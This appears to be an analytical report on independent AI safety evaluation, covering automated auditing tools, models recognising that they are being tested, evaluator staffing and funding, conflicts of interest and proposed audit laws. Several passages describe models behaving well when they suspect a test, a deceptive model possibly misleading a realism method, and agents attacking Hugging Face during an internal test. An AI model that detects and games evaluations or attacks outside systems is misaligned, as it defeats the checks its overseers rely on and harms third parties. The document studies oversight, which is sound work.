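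Evaluators also depend on developers for tools. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* says the company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. An outsider who ran the standard scenarios on a new Claude model would largely repeat the developer's own test, and the developer might already have corrected the behaviour those scenarios reveal. But outsiders can change Petri, write their own scenarios and choose another company's model as the auditor. AISI used an early version of Petri when it tested Sonnet 4.5.

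Computing power and models are harder to replace. The Hugging Face investigators relied on OpenAI for both, and few non-profits could pay about $400,000 for computing in every investigation. An evaluator could use a rival developer's model to keep a model from judging its own conduct, but the developer being evaluated would have to let the rival's model read its confidential records.

Ordinary models are also bad at playing criminals. *ANCHOR* (2026), a proposed method for testing AI agents, points out that existing auditor models either refuse to play a user with catastrophic aims or fail to get the model under test to do the harmful work, which makes the risk look smaller than it is. Human attackers and model versions without the usual refusals don't have this problem, but developers control who gets those versions.

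### Models that recognise tests

An automated auditor can hold thousands of conversations, but those conversations are useful only if the model behaves as it would in ordinary use. If it behaves well whenever it suspects a test, ten thousand clean transcripts may be no better evidence than ten. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* compares an early and a late version of a model from one training run. The rate at which the model showed awareness of being tested rose from 2% in the early version to 20.6% in the late one.

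Models can often recognise automated tests easily, because the auditor has to invent everything around the model. Early versions of Petri gave models tools with vague names, and some transcripts contained dates from before the model's training had ended. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic rewrote the scenarios and added a filter that rejects implausible steps, which together cut recognition by a median of 47.3% on Claude models. The changes also made the opportunities to misbehave less prominent, and some models missed them, so a lower rate of misbehaviour could mean that the test had become weaker.

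Researchers measure realism by showing a model two transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asking which is real. If the model can't tell them apart, it will choose the test half the time. In March 2026, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme gave the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code from actual deployments. The model then chose the test transcript 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. Access helps here because the developer has the best supply of such material, though Goyal and colleagues didn't measure this benefit.

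More computing power can also make audits more realistic. *Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes a method, developed with AISI and Anthropic, in which the auditor drafts each step several times and the model under test picks the most realistic version. The realism win rate tripled for three of the four models tested, and the models mentioned being tested about half as often. But each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing power again, and the win rate stayed below 50%. The method also relies on honest advice from the model under test, which a deceptive model might not give.

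Evaluators with a fixed computing budget have to choose between making tests longer and making them more realistic. Spending the same amount on longer tests exposed more bad behaviour in current models, but realism will matter more if later models deliberately behave well in tests. Evaluators also can't apply a standard correction for models' awareness of being tested. When that awareness fell, bad behaviour increased in Claude models but decreased in some other models.

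All of these studies rely on what a model writes, but a model might recognise a test without mentioning it. People reading the transcripts can't detect this any better than software can. White-box tools might detect some of it, but nobody can yet be confident that they detect all of it. An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by examining records of the model's normal work inside the company, since that work was not a test.

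### The work left for people

Automation saves the most time in building tests. Anthropic's researchers spent more than an afternoon setting up an experiment on how much models rely on their written reasoning. Months later, they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes, though they already knew which experiment they wanted. Anthropic found that the models of 2025 were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or new research directions, so people still had to supply the ideas.

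| Work | What software did | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Build a test | Simulated the user and the surrounding software | Decide what to look for, describe the situation, correct unrealistic details |
| Run it | Held hundreds of conversations at once | Get access to the right models |
| Read the transcripts | Scored and summarised every one | Read the worst cases and a sample of the rest |
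| Identify a hidden fault | Suggested possible faults, many of them wrong | Test each suggestion and judge how serious it is |
| Check the company's records and conduct | Nothing, since no experiment covered it | Ask for missing records, interview staff, compare promises with decisions |

The work in the last row limits the savings, much as waiting for computers can limit the gain from faster researchers. Suppose a team of six spends half its time on interviews, company records and arguments over what it may publish. Even if software did the other half, the testing and reading, instantly, the six could do the work of only twelve.

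The remaining work also demands more experience. A junior employee could read a thousand ordinary transcripts with a checklist, and software can now do most of that. It is harder to replace someone like Bowman, who could look at a few dozen strange transcripts and tell sabotage from a model's usual mistakes. Automation therefore reduces an evaluator's need for readers much more than its need for senior specialists.

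## How many evaluators there are, and who is asking for them

Few of those senior specialists work outside the developers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Andrew Freedman says the whole evaluation field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Freedman heads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent checks on AI companies.

Most of these organisations are small. CNBC (2026) gives recent staff counts for METR and for Vals AI, a company that measures how well models do the work of particular industries. METR also lists its technical staff on its website, in two slightly different versions.

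| Organisation | Date | People | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Early August 2026 | About 35 | All staff |
| METR | October 2026 | Fewer than 50 | Full-time staff |
| METR | 2026, undated | 25 to 27 technical, 6 or 7 in operations | People named on its website, without leadership and policy staff |
| Vals AI | Start of 2026 | 8 | All staff |
| Vals AI | October 2026 | About 30 | All staff |
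| Anthropic | End of September 2026 | 5,300 | All staff |
| OpenAI | October 2026 | Thousands | All staff |

The number of technical people matters most, because they run the tests and read the results, though some build software instead. If all six researchers at Anthropic come from this group, that one company takes up nearly a quarter of it.

Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Anthropic grew by an average of about 48 people a week, roughly the size of METR's entire staff.

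A full count of the field would also need figures for Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio, and for the government bodies in Britain, the United States and the EU. If there are 40 organisations, an average of 10 people each gives a total of 400, and an average of 30 gives 1,200. According to a documentary cited in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, fewer than 200 people focus specifically on AI safety, compared with more than 20,000 working on artificial general intelligence. The figure of 200 is hard to believe unless it rests on a very narrow definition, since METR alone would be about a fifth of it.

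Governments could change these totals quickly. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that a draft bill from June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for three years. If CAISI spent all of it on staff, at half a million dollars per person a year, it could pay for 200 people. But Congress would still have to pass the bill and then provide the money.

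### What limits growth

Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, told Business Insider in August 2026 that METR was short of people, not money, according to Business Standard. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026) adds that she would ideally make the team many times larger. Her colleague Neev Parikh said that the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study and that he would like to see ten times as many people in the field.

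METR's pay supports this. Jobera's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), a copy of METR's March advert, gives a pay range of $285,548 to $503,116. In 2024, METR offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. The jobs may not be identical, but the bottom of the range rose by 81% and the top by 38%. METR now describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI developers.

METR can't offer shares, though. Its president, Chris Painter, mentioned this when he discussed why more company employees don't join. With Anthropic preparing to go public, a researcher who chooses METR may be giving up more than a year's salary.

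Money was a constraint until recently. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million in funding through a philanthropic initiative, and CNBC puts METR's total contributions for 2024 at $13.6 million. METR was still seeking funding for all its main lines of work in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). In the six months to August 2026, it raised commitments of about $71 million. If an employee costs $500,000 a year including benefits, that would pay for 142 person-years, enough to employ 35 people for four years or 70 for two, before any spending on computing.

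So Barnes is probably right about METR in 2026. Her account may not hold for smaller evaluators, which don't all have METR's reputation with donors.

In its report on March to June 2026, METR credits "strong interest from candidates" for its hiring and says it recruited researchers from top PhD programmes, gave full-time jobs to some of its contractors and found an experienced chief operating officer. There could still be a shortage if many people apply but few can already lead an investigation. New graduates can learn to do this, but somebody has to teach them. Suppose each newcomer takes up a fifth of a senior colleague's time for six months. Hiring ten at once would then occupy the equivalent of two senior people for half a year, just when developers are asking for more of them.

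Vals AI has grown much faster in proportion, from 8 people to about 30 within the year, and it raised $40 million in August. But it tests skills such as accounting and law, and someone who is good at writing those tests may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its aims.

METR's staff used to think that companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger obstacle than METR's own capacity, though they admitted that METR couldn't promise every leading developer a thorough evaluation at short notice. They had in mind jobs that need little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe.

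Both views can be right, each for its own period. An evaluator needs both people and access, and whichever is scarcer limits how much it can do. If a developer offers one short test a year, a second team has nothing to do. In 2026, four developers let METR study their internal models, Anthropic took in six METR researchers, and OpenAI agreed to let METR examine a training run. METR's staff also grew, but probably not as fast as its opportunities. This explanation fits the timing, though nobody has measured how much work METR turned away in either period.

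Evaluators still often get poor access, which makes the shortage of people worse. NPR reports that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model and agreed to do it in five business days, but got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

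Suppose an evaluation takes 40 person-days. Two people can do it in 20 business days, but finishing in four would take at least ten people, all of them free when the developer asks for the evaluation. Longer notice from developers would therefore relieve the shortage without anyone hiring more people.

Better access creates security work, because evaluators have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. As an evaluator with half a dozen operations staff holds more of the developers' secrets, it will need more security specialists in addition to the people who test models.

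### Laws and promises that call for auditors

Requests for METR's help have come from governments, businesses and even religious groups, according to 金融界. Legislators are now adding to the demand.

| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies signed in September 2026; voluntary | Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act recommends outside evaluators; the voluntary code calls for them in some cases | Independent tests of general-purpose models |
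| Two California laws | The governor signed both in September 2026 | A framework for independent verifiers and a state register of AI auditors |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | An audit every year |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Before a House committee in September 2026 | Reviews by licensed private verifiers |

NPR reported in September 2026 that no law required outside evaluation. Illinois SB 315 is an exception, but its audits don't start until 2028, so it has not yet forced any developer to find an auditor.

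Accounts of the European rules also differ. NPR describes outside evaluation as a recommendation of the EU's AI Act, while *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says the code of practice requires it in some cases. Both can be accurate, because only companies that sign the code take on its commitments.

California's laws deal mainly with the supply of auditors. They use a model that Fathom promotes, in which the government licenses private bodies called independent verification organisations (IVOs) to check AI companies. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two bills. A framework and a register make auditors easier to find and compare, but they don't create much work for auditors unless developers choose to use auditors or another law requires it. CNBC reports that Connecticut and Virginia have taken similar steps.

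The FRONTIER Act could create the most work. It grew out of the June draft, which would have required twice-yearly audits of developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). CAISI would have certified the auditors. The sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July as H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the Act's duties vary with the developer's size and include independent audits and incident reports.

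In mid-September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package could be ready for a floor vote in December. The larger package faces strong opposition because it would stop states, for three years, from regulating how companies build AI models.

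The number of auditors such a law would need depends on how deep the audits go. Tech Times names Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies the June draft would cover. Auditing each one twice a year would mean eight audits. If each took 12 person-weeks, the upper estimate for the Hugging Face investigation, two full-time people could do them all. If each took 100 person-weeks, as Apollo's work at OpenAI did, they would require 16 people, equal to more than half of METR's technical staff. A shortage of auditors could go unnoticed, because shallow audits could be enough to comply with the law.

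Published accounts of the FRONTIER Act mention no minimum number of auditors and describe licensing as the way to ensure competence. Fathom (2026), which helped draft the bill, explains that the bill sets a single standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and lets competing verifiers develop their own methods. The government could revoke the licence of a verifier whose work failed in practice.

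This is sensible in a young field, where a fixed headcount or testing method would soon be out of date. But revoking a licence punishes a bad audit only after somebody discovers it. To refuse incompetent applicants at the start, the licensing body needs its own experts, and it would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the verifiers.

Painter thinks clear rules would help the field grow very quickly, partly because more employees of AI companies might be willing to join METR. A fixed start date also lets evaluators hire in advance. A graduate who joins an evaluator in early 2027 will have a year of experience when the Illinois audits begin.

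### Who pays

METR takes no fee for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it accepts free use of the companies' models. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the EU AI Office. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says the free computing and its work with non-public models "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". This incentive is not trivial, since OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing for the Hugging Face investigation alone.

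Donations keep an evaluator's income from depending on its verdict on any company, but donors may lose interest, and few evaluators can raise $71 million. Fees can bring in people faster, because a large consultancy can move existing employees to a paying client, whereas a charity has to raise the money before it recruits.

Anthropic chose to pay fees when it brought in Accenture's Faculty, citing the importance and urgency of the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They won't spend all of that on evaluation, but 7% of $1 billion would equal what METR raised in its record half-year.

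Accenture was already working with Anthropic through a joint group, set up in December 2025, that promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. If Faculty wrote a harsh report, Accenture could lose much more than the fee for the evaluation. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer they assess. These evaluators might compete with Accenture for the same work, but their objection is a good one. NPR found that the companies' press releases didn't mention the potential conflict of interest.

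Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's policy on outside testing, says the company compensates assessors with either money or subsidised computing.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion to $100 billion a year would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large listed companies. At half a million dollars a person, one company's contribution would pay for 20 to 100 evaluators.

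The fund would remove the evaluator's fear of losing a client, but it would tie the budget to how much companies spend on buildings and chips, which has little to do with how much there is to check. Its managers would also have to resist pressure from the companies that finance it. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent non-profit to run the fund, which they say would also ease the antitrust concerns that can arise when competitors pool resources.

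A speaker in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarized the central rule as "auditees can pay but not select". He was most confident that any explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on the companies' money. Anthropic also says that pooled or government money should pay for evaluation in the long run, though it hasn't said when it would stop paying Faculty itself.

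Freedman makes a related argument for licensing. Without government oversight, he told CNBC, evaluators that depend on a few large developers for revenue may "start rubber-stamping stuff" to stay in favour. His own plan for a competitive market could have the same problem if developers were free to choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

A developer can also try to buy an evaluator. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire, one of its four outside assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire deserves credit for refusing, but the purchase would have removed one of the field's few dozen organisations, and no donor could have matched the offer.

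### Staff who move between developers and evaluators

Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. People with that background know what records a developer keeps, which shortcuts its engineers take and what an evasive answer sounds like. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the British safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety, told NPR that evaluators need expertise, and "that'll probably mean that their paths, their careers have crossed" with the people they assess.

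An evaluator who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie point out that employees often have to wait before they can sell, so an evaluator could lose money by writing an unfavourable report. An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer later has a similar reason to be lenient. METR disclosed in one report that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some developers' staff, and that some people directly involved in the project had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR has since adopted a conflict-of-interest policy, under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

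A strict rule would make evaluations hard to staff at such a small organisation. If a third of METR's 27 technical staff had ties to one developer and were barred from evaluating it, 18 would remain, and some of those would already be busy elsewhere. Disclosure would keep more people available and let readers judge for themselves, though readers can't easily tell whether a friendship affected a conclusion. METR could keep people with shares in the developer or close relationships there out of the final judgment while still asking them how the company works.

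Talking to outside evaluators can also be risky for a developer's employees. CNBC reports that Balesni and Korbak, two of the safety researchers OpenAI fired, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputed his account. If he is right, evaluators may find it harder to learn from their contacts at OpenAI and to recruit them.

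A researcher who moves from one evaluator to another doesn't add to the supply. METR now lists Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, among its technical staff. If he has left Redwood, the number of people able to do such an investigation hasn't changed. A researcher who leaves a developer for METR does increase that number, so a ban on hiring from developers would close off one of the few sources of trained people.

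## An estimate for one large developer

The number of people needed to evaluate one developer can be estimated from a list of tasks, how many times a year each recurs, and how much work each takes every time. The estimate below is only an illustration. Some of its inputs come from real engagements and others are guesses.

staff = (sum of repetitions a year × person-weeks each) ÷ 44 × 1.5

A full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, sickness and training. The factor of 1.5 adds one support person for every two evaluators, to cover engineering, security, legal work and editing.

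### A narrow case

Suppose an outside body checks one developer for five risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, deceptive behaviour by the model, and harm to users in distress. The developer releases four major models a year. Testing one model for one risk takes three people two weeks, or 6 person-weeks. The two weeks is based on the time METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, but the team of three is a guess.

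The same body also carries out four investigations inside the company, looks into two serious incidents, reviews two of the developer's risk reports, and keeps two people reading internal records all year. The table compares these assumptions with the closest real engagements.

| Task | Assumed inputs | Person-weeks | Closest real engagements | Person-weeks with those inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
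| Test new models | 5 risks × 4 models × 6 | 120 | None with a published team size | 120 |
| Investigate inside the company | 4 × 12 | 48 | 6 for the test of OpenAI's monitoring; about 100 planned for Apollo Research | 118 (three at 6, one at 100) |
| Investigate incidents | 2 × 10 | 20 | Up to 12 for the Hugging Face attack | 24 |
| Review risk reports | 2 × 8 | 16 | Four reviews of Anthropic in 2026, at roughly 8 each | 32 |
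| Read internal records | 2 people × 44 | 88 | Six METR researchers at Anthropic | 264 |
| Total | | 292 | | 558 |
| Evaluators | | 6.6 | | 12.7 |
| Staff with support | | 10 | | 19 |

The assumed inputs give about 10 people, and the real ones give nearly twice that. But the larger figure combines Anthropic's arrangements with OpenAI's, and neither company has hosted all of this work. It may also count some work twice, since an embedded team could do the investigations and reviews itself. Without the rows for investigations and reviews, the total falls to 408 person-weeks, or 14 people with support.

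Even the narrow case, 20 rounds of testing a year at one developer, is much more testing than METR's two pre-release evaluations in 2026.

Two incidents a year may be too few. In July 2026, Anthropic found three in one review of its cybersecurity tests. It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything, so companies probably can't rely on victims to report such events. Twelve person-weeks may also be too little for an incident as large as the Hugging Face attack. METR's investigators couldn't repeat some of their early analyses on the full set of transcripts, and they never learned how the agents' last big experiment on the scoring software ended.

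### A broad case

Stein and colleagues assumed that gathering evidence on a single risk could take up to 12 auditors. Covering five risks with 12 auditors each would take 60 people, or 90 with support staff.

A team of twelve could check a developer in all four ways. On cyberattacks, for example, five people might test new models and attack the filters, three might track incidents and the developer's own monitoring, two might compare its promises with its records, and two might study how the public misuses the product.

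The estimate of 90 people assumes that everyone works on the developer all year, which Stein and colleagues don't claim. It also uses their maximum of twelve people per risk. If twelve people worked on each risk for only one month per major model, the total would be 240 person-months a year. That equals 20 full-time evaluators, or 30 people including support staff, a third of the original estimate.

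### Which inputs make the difference

The next table changes one input of the narrow case at a time.

| Change to the narrow case | Extra person-weeks | Staff with support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 |
| Ten risks instead of five, or eight models instead of four | 120 | 14 |
| 30 person-weeks for each test instead of 6 | 480 | 26 |
| Two people checking the company's conduct all year | 88 | 13 |
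| Four people testing its security all year | 176 | 16 |
| Four studies of public use, each by three people for three months | 156 | 15 |

The estimate depends most on the depth of testing. Thirty person-weeks for each test is close to the low end of what practitioners told Stein and colleagues, which was about 40 person-months for each new model across all risks. At the high end of the practitioners' estimates, testing four models would take 133 people, not counting support staff.

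The number of risks, the number of models and the depth of each test also multiply together. An evaluator that tested eight models for five risks at 30 person-weeks each, and also covered conduct, security and public use, would need about 61 people. Most of the gap between 10 and 90 people therefore comes from what the evaluator agrees to check and how thoroughly, and little of it comes from the size of the developer.

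The work may have to be repeated more than four times a year, because developers also change filters, instructions and software between releases. If these changes came monthly, a full round of tests after each one would take 360 person-weeks a year instead of 120. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance on a fixed schedule, carry out extra reviews after a release or a serious incident, and leave the rest to automated monitoring. Each finding would list the conditions under which it holds, and would lapse when one of them changed. This could keep the human work close to four rounds a year, but somebody would still have to judge which changes matter. If a developer made a dangerous change that looked minor, the old finding might stay in force.

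### Where the number of users comes in

The number of users is not one of these inputs, so the narrow case would still come to 10 people if OpenAI's weekly users doubled and everything else stayed the same.

The work would grow if the company also added products or languages. A new product that behaves differently, such as an agent that controls the user's computer, might need its own round of tests for all five risks. At 6 person-weeks per risk, the round would take 30 person-weeks, or about one more person with support.

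Covering many languages takes relatively little staff time if software does the reading. A fluent speaker should still check that the invented cases planted in each language sound real. At two minutes per case, checking 300 cases takes 10 hours per language, so 50 languages would take 500 hours, or about 13 person-weeks. It is harder to find fluent speakers of all 50 languages who understand the harm in question and want only a day or two of work.

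More users could also mean more incidents, though the worst known ones didn't come from public use. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic found its three incidents in tests too. How many agents a company runs and what it lets them do are probably better guides to this part of the work than how many customers it has.

The severity threshold for outside investigations matters even more. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents. If each took 12 person-weeks, investigating them all would occupy 33 people for a year, including support staff. No evaluator would examine all 80 that closely, but someone independent has to choose which ones to investigate, because a developer making that choice can steer investigators away from the incident it least wants them to see.

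### What an evaluator spends on support

METR's staffing is the best available check on the factor of 1.5. Its website lists 7 operations staff and 25 technical staff, so operations alone add 28%. If 25 of its roughly 35 employees in August were technical, everyone else added 40%. Some of the technical staff also build software for their colleagues instead of evaluating models. If three of them do, 13 people support 22 evaluators, which adds 59%. Adding half for support staff is therefore reasonable for an organisation of METR's size, and that half doesn't include the consultants and outside lawyers METR hires.

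Much of this support protects other companies' secrets. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model know about it, and they call it by an animal codename even when talking to each other. They make a private copy of METR's software for each evaluation so colleagues can't see what they are testing. New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one training, because secrets can slip out in unexpected ways. For example, a screen outside a meeting room may show the title of a calendar entry, and a researcher who denies having access to one model may reveal which models METR does have. METR also keeps a log of slips and near misses, and has its security tested at least once a year.

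These rules also make a small staff less flexible. A colleague can't simply take over for a tester who falls ill during a ten-day evaluation, or give a second opinion on a strange transcript.

METR had two security incidents in 2026 even with such precautions. In March, according to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal server when a software fault turned off the login. Attackers took a key to a developer's public models and used it for three weeks. They consumed about $600,000 of credits, more than the $500,000 assumed here as the yearly cost of an employee. The developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have alerted it. METR's staff were also accustomed to heavy usage and spurious error messages, and not all of them could see on the dashboard which requests had hit the developer's limits.

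In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished results accessible, including some from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR paid a bounty for the report. The attackers had probed the same part of the system, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

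A shutdown like that could seriously disrupt an evaluation in progress. Losing three days of a ten-day window would cut the testing time by nearly a third, and the developer may not extend the deadline.

METR has since hired a security lead, plans to add a full-time security engineer, and has bought more help from its consultants. In the narrow case, the allowance is 3.3 people, and those two employees would take up 60% of it.

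Negotiation takes up much of the rest. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR needed help from lawyers at Neal & Leroy and approval from each of the four companies for the non-public facts it wanted to use. The companies' employees had to contribute too, and METR thanks them for substantial effort on a process that had no template. METR also showed its post about the two security incidents to several AI companies before publication, and made minor wording changes.

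A flat 50% for support staff is probably too low for a small organisation and too high for a large one. Six evaluators need a security lead, a lawyer and someone to run the organisation, but sixty don't need ten times as many support staff. A more realistic allowance might be five support staff for any organisation, plus one for every five evaluators. This is also a guess. It raises the narrow case from 10 people to 13 and lowers the broad case from 90 to 77.

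### Six developers

For the six firms that Stein and colleagues counted, the original estimates total 60 people in the narrow case and 540 in the broad case. With the revised allowance, the totals are 78 and 462.

Evaluators could save some of that labour by sharing tests. A task that measures skill at cyberattacks works on any company's model, so one team can write it for everyone. But investigating an incident at OpenAI takes the same work no matter how many other companies the investigators know. The table assumes that building tests takes half of the testing time in the narrow case and a third of all evaluators' time in the broad case.

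| Arrangement for six developers | Narrow case | Broad case |
|---|---|---|
| Six evaluators that share nothing | 78 | 462 |
| Six evaluators that share tests | 70 | 342 |
| One evaluator for all six, with one set of fixed costs | 45 | 317 |

In the narrow case, sharing overheads saves more than sharing tests, because five of the organisation's 13 people are support staff. Sharing tests matters much more in the broad case.

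Some sharing already happens. METR has open-sourced Hawk, its software for running large numbers of evaluations, and says it is for others to use, including at least one government unit. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered four developers in one exercise, and a repeat should take less work because the agreements and the report structure now exist.

A single evaluator for the whole industry would be a bad way to save money, though. If it misunderstood a risk, it would probably make the same mistake at all six companies, and there would be nobody with comparable access to correct it. A thief who got into its systems might find all six companies' secrets. It also couldn't move people freely between companies, because a developer might not accept researchers who had seen a rival's confidential plans. Several evaluators could avoid most of these problems while still sharing tests and software,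 but they would need 25 extra people in either case.

Published budgets offer a rough check on the totals. In November 2025, METR said that each of its three main lines of work (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. At half a million dollars a person, the combined $15 million would pay for 30 people if METR spent nothing on computing. That is two-thirds of the 45 people a single evaluator would need for the narrow case, though METR doesn't specialise in biological weapons or in harm to distressed users. The narrow estimate is therefore at least in line with what a working evaluator thought it could use.

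The broad case far exceeds any such budget, but the industry could afford it. Six evaluators that shared tests would need 342 people, at about $171 million a year. Under Koivula and Tlaie's proposed common fund, six companies paying $10 million to $50 million each would contribute $60 million to $300 million in total. Recruiting enough people would be much harder, because even METR struggles to fill its posts.
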